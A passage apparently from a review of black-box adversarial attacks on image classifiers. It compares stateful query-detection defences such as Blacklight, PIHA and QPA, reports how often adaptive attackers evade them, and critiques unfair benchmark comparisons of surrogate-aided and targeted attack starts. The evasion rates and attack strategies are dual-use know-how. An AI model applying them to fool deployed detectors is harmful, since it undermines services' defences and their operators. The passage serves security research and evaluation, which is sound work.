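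QPA took about 18 queries on average to detect an attack on ImageNet. That is more than Blacklight usually took, but an ImageNet-sized boundary search with 26 halvings would still be unfinished by then. On ImageNet, none of the three defences flagged more than 0.14% of harmless queries, but Blacklight flagged 13% of them in the Boundary Attack test on handwritten digits.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that a series of similar harmless images, such as stills from a security camera, can also look like an attack. It describes a defence called boundary detection, which doesn't depend on similarity. This flags accounts that send many images for which the model's two highest probabilities are almost equal. A service can check this even if it returns only labels, because it computes the probabilities anyway. The method targets label-only attacks, which send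 most of their queries near the decision boundary. Its weakness is that an attacker who is already sending images near the boundary may be close to success.

Attackers who adapt to stateful defences have often avoided detection. In tests by Li and colleagues, their success rates were 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA, but only 4% against QPA.

Monitoring also changes how much an attacker gains by avoiding flagged queries. The cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues doesn't account for stateful defences. Their inward searches replace a few flagged queries with thousands of closely spaced images along one line, which is the kind of pattern these defences are designed to detect.

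### Was the other attack given the same help?

Claims that one attack beats another are often based on comparing attackers who know different things. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, a score-based attack by Tashiro and colleagues. It used four surrogate models and averaged 1,242 queries, while Square Attack used no surrogates and averaged 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first sent the target an adversarial image made on the surrogates, and ran Square Attack only if that image failed. The average fell to 117 queries, with success on every image.

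The same problem affects several comparisons of starting points. Park and colleagues took their first direction from a surrogate model, so a fairer test would have let HopSkipJump start from an image made on the same surrogate. GuidedRay had a similar advantage over its rivals because it used extra target images, as did QAIR because it used a surrogate.

Suya and colleagues found that most surrogate attacks assume training data that closely resembles the target's. Almost no work covers what they consider a more realistic case, an attacker with plenty of data from a different source. Many targeted starts make a similar assumption. *Copy and Paste* and CGBA took their target pictures from ImageNet to attack networks trained on ImageNet. An attacker facing a private service would have to find suitable pictures elsewhere, and might not know exactly what the service counts as an example of the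 label.

A starting point can also seem to need little computation because researchers count only part of the work. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time, since a fixed number of steps favours methods with slow steps. When they ran one attack for longer, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still finished sooner than a rival that had taken 40 steps. Shahgir and colleagues' learned starting point eliminated most of the attack steps on vision-language models, but that comparison excludes the time needed to train the generator. Training it saves time overall only for an attacker with many images to alter.

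Easy tests can hide differences between starting points. Suya and colleagues recommend including targeted attacks, tight distance limits and models trained to resist attacks, because nearly every method succeeds on an undefended model with a loose distance limit. For example, the results after 5,000 queries alone don't show DPAttack's early lead over RayS and ADBA on ResNet-50.
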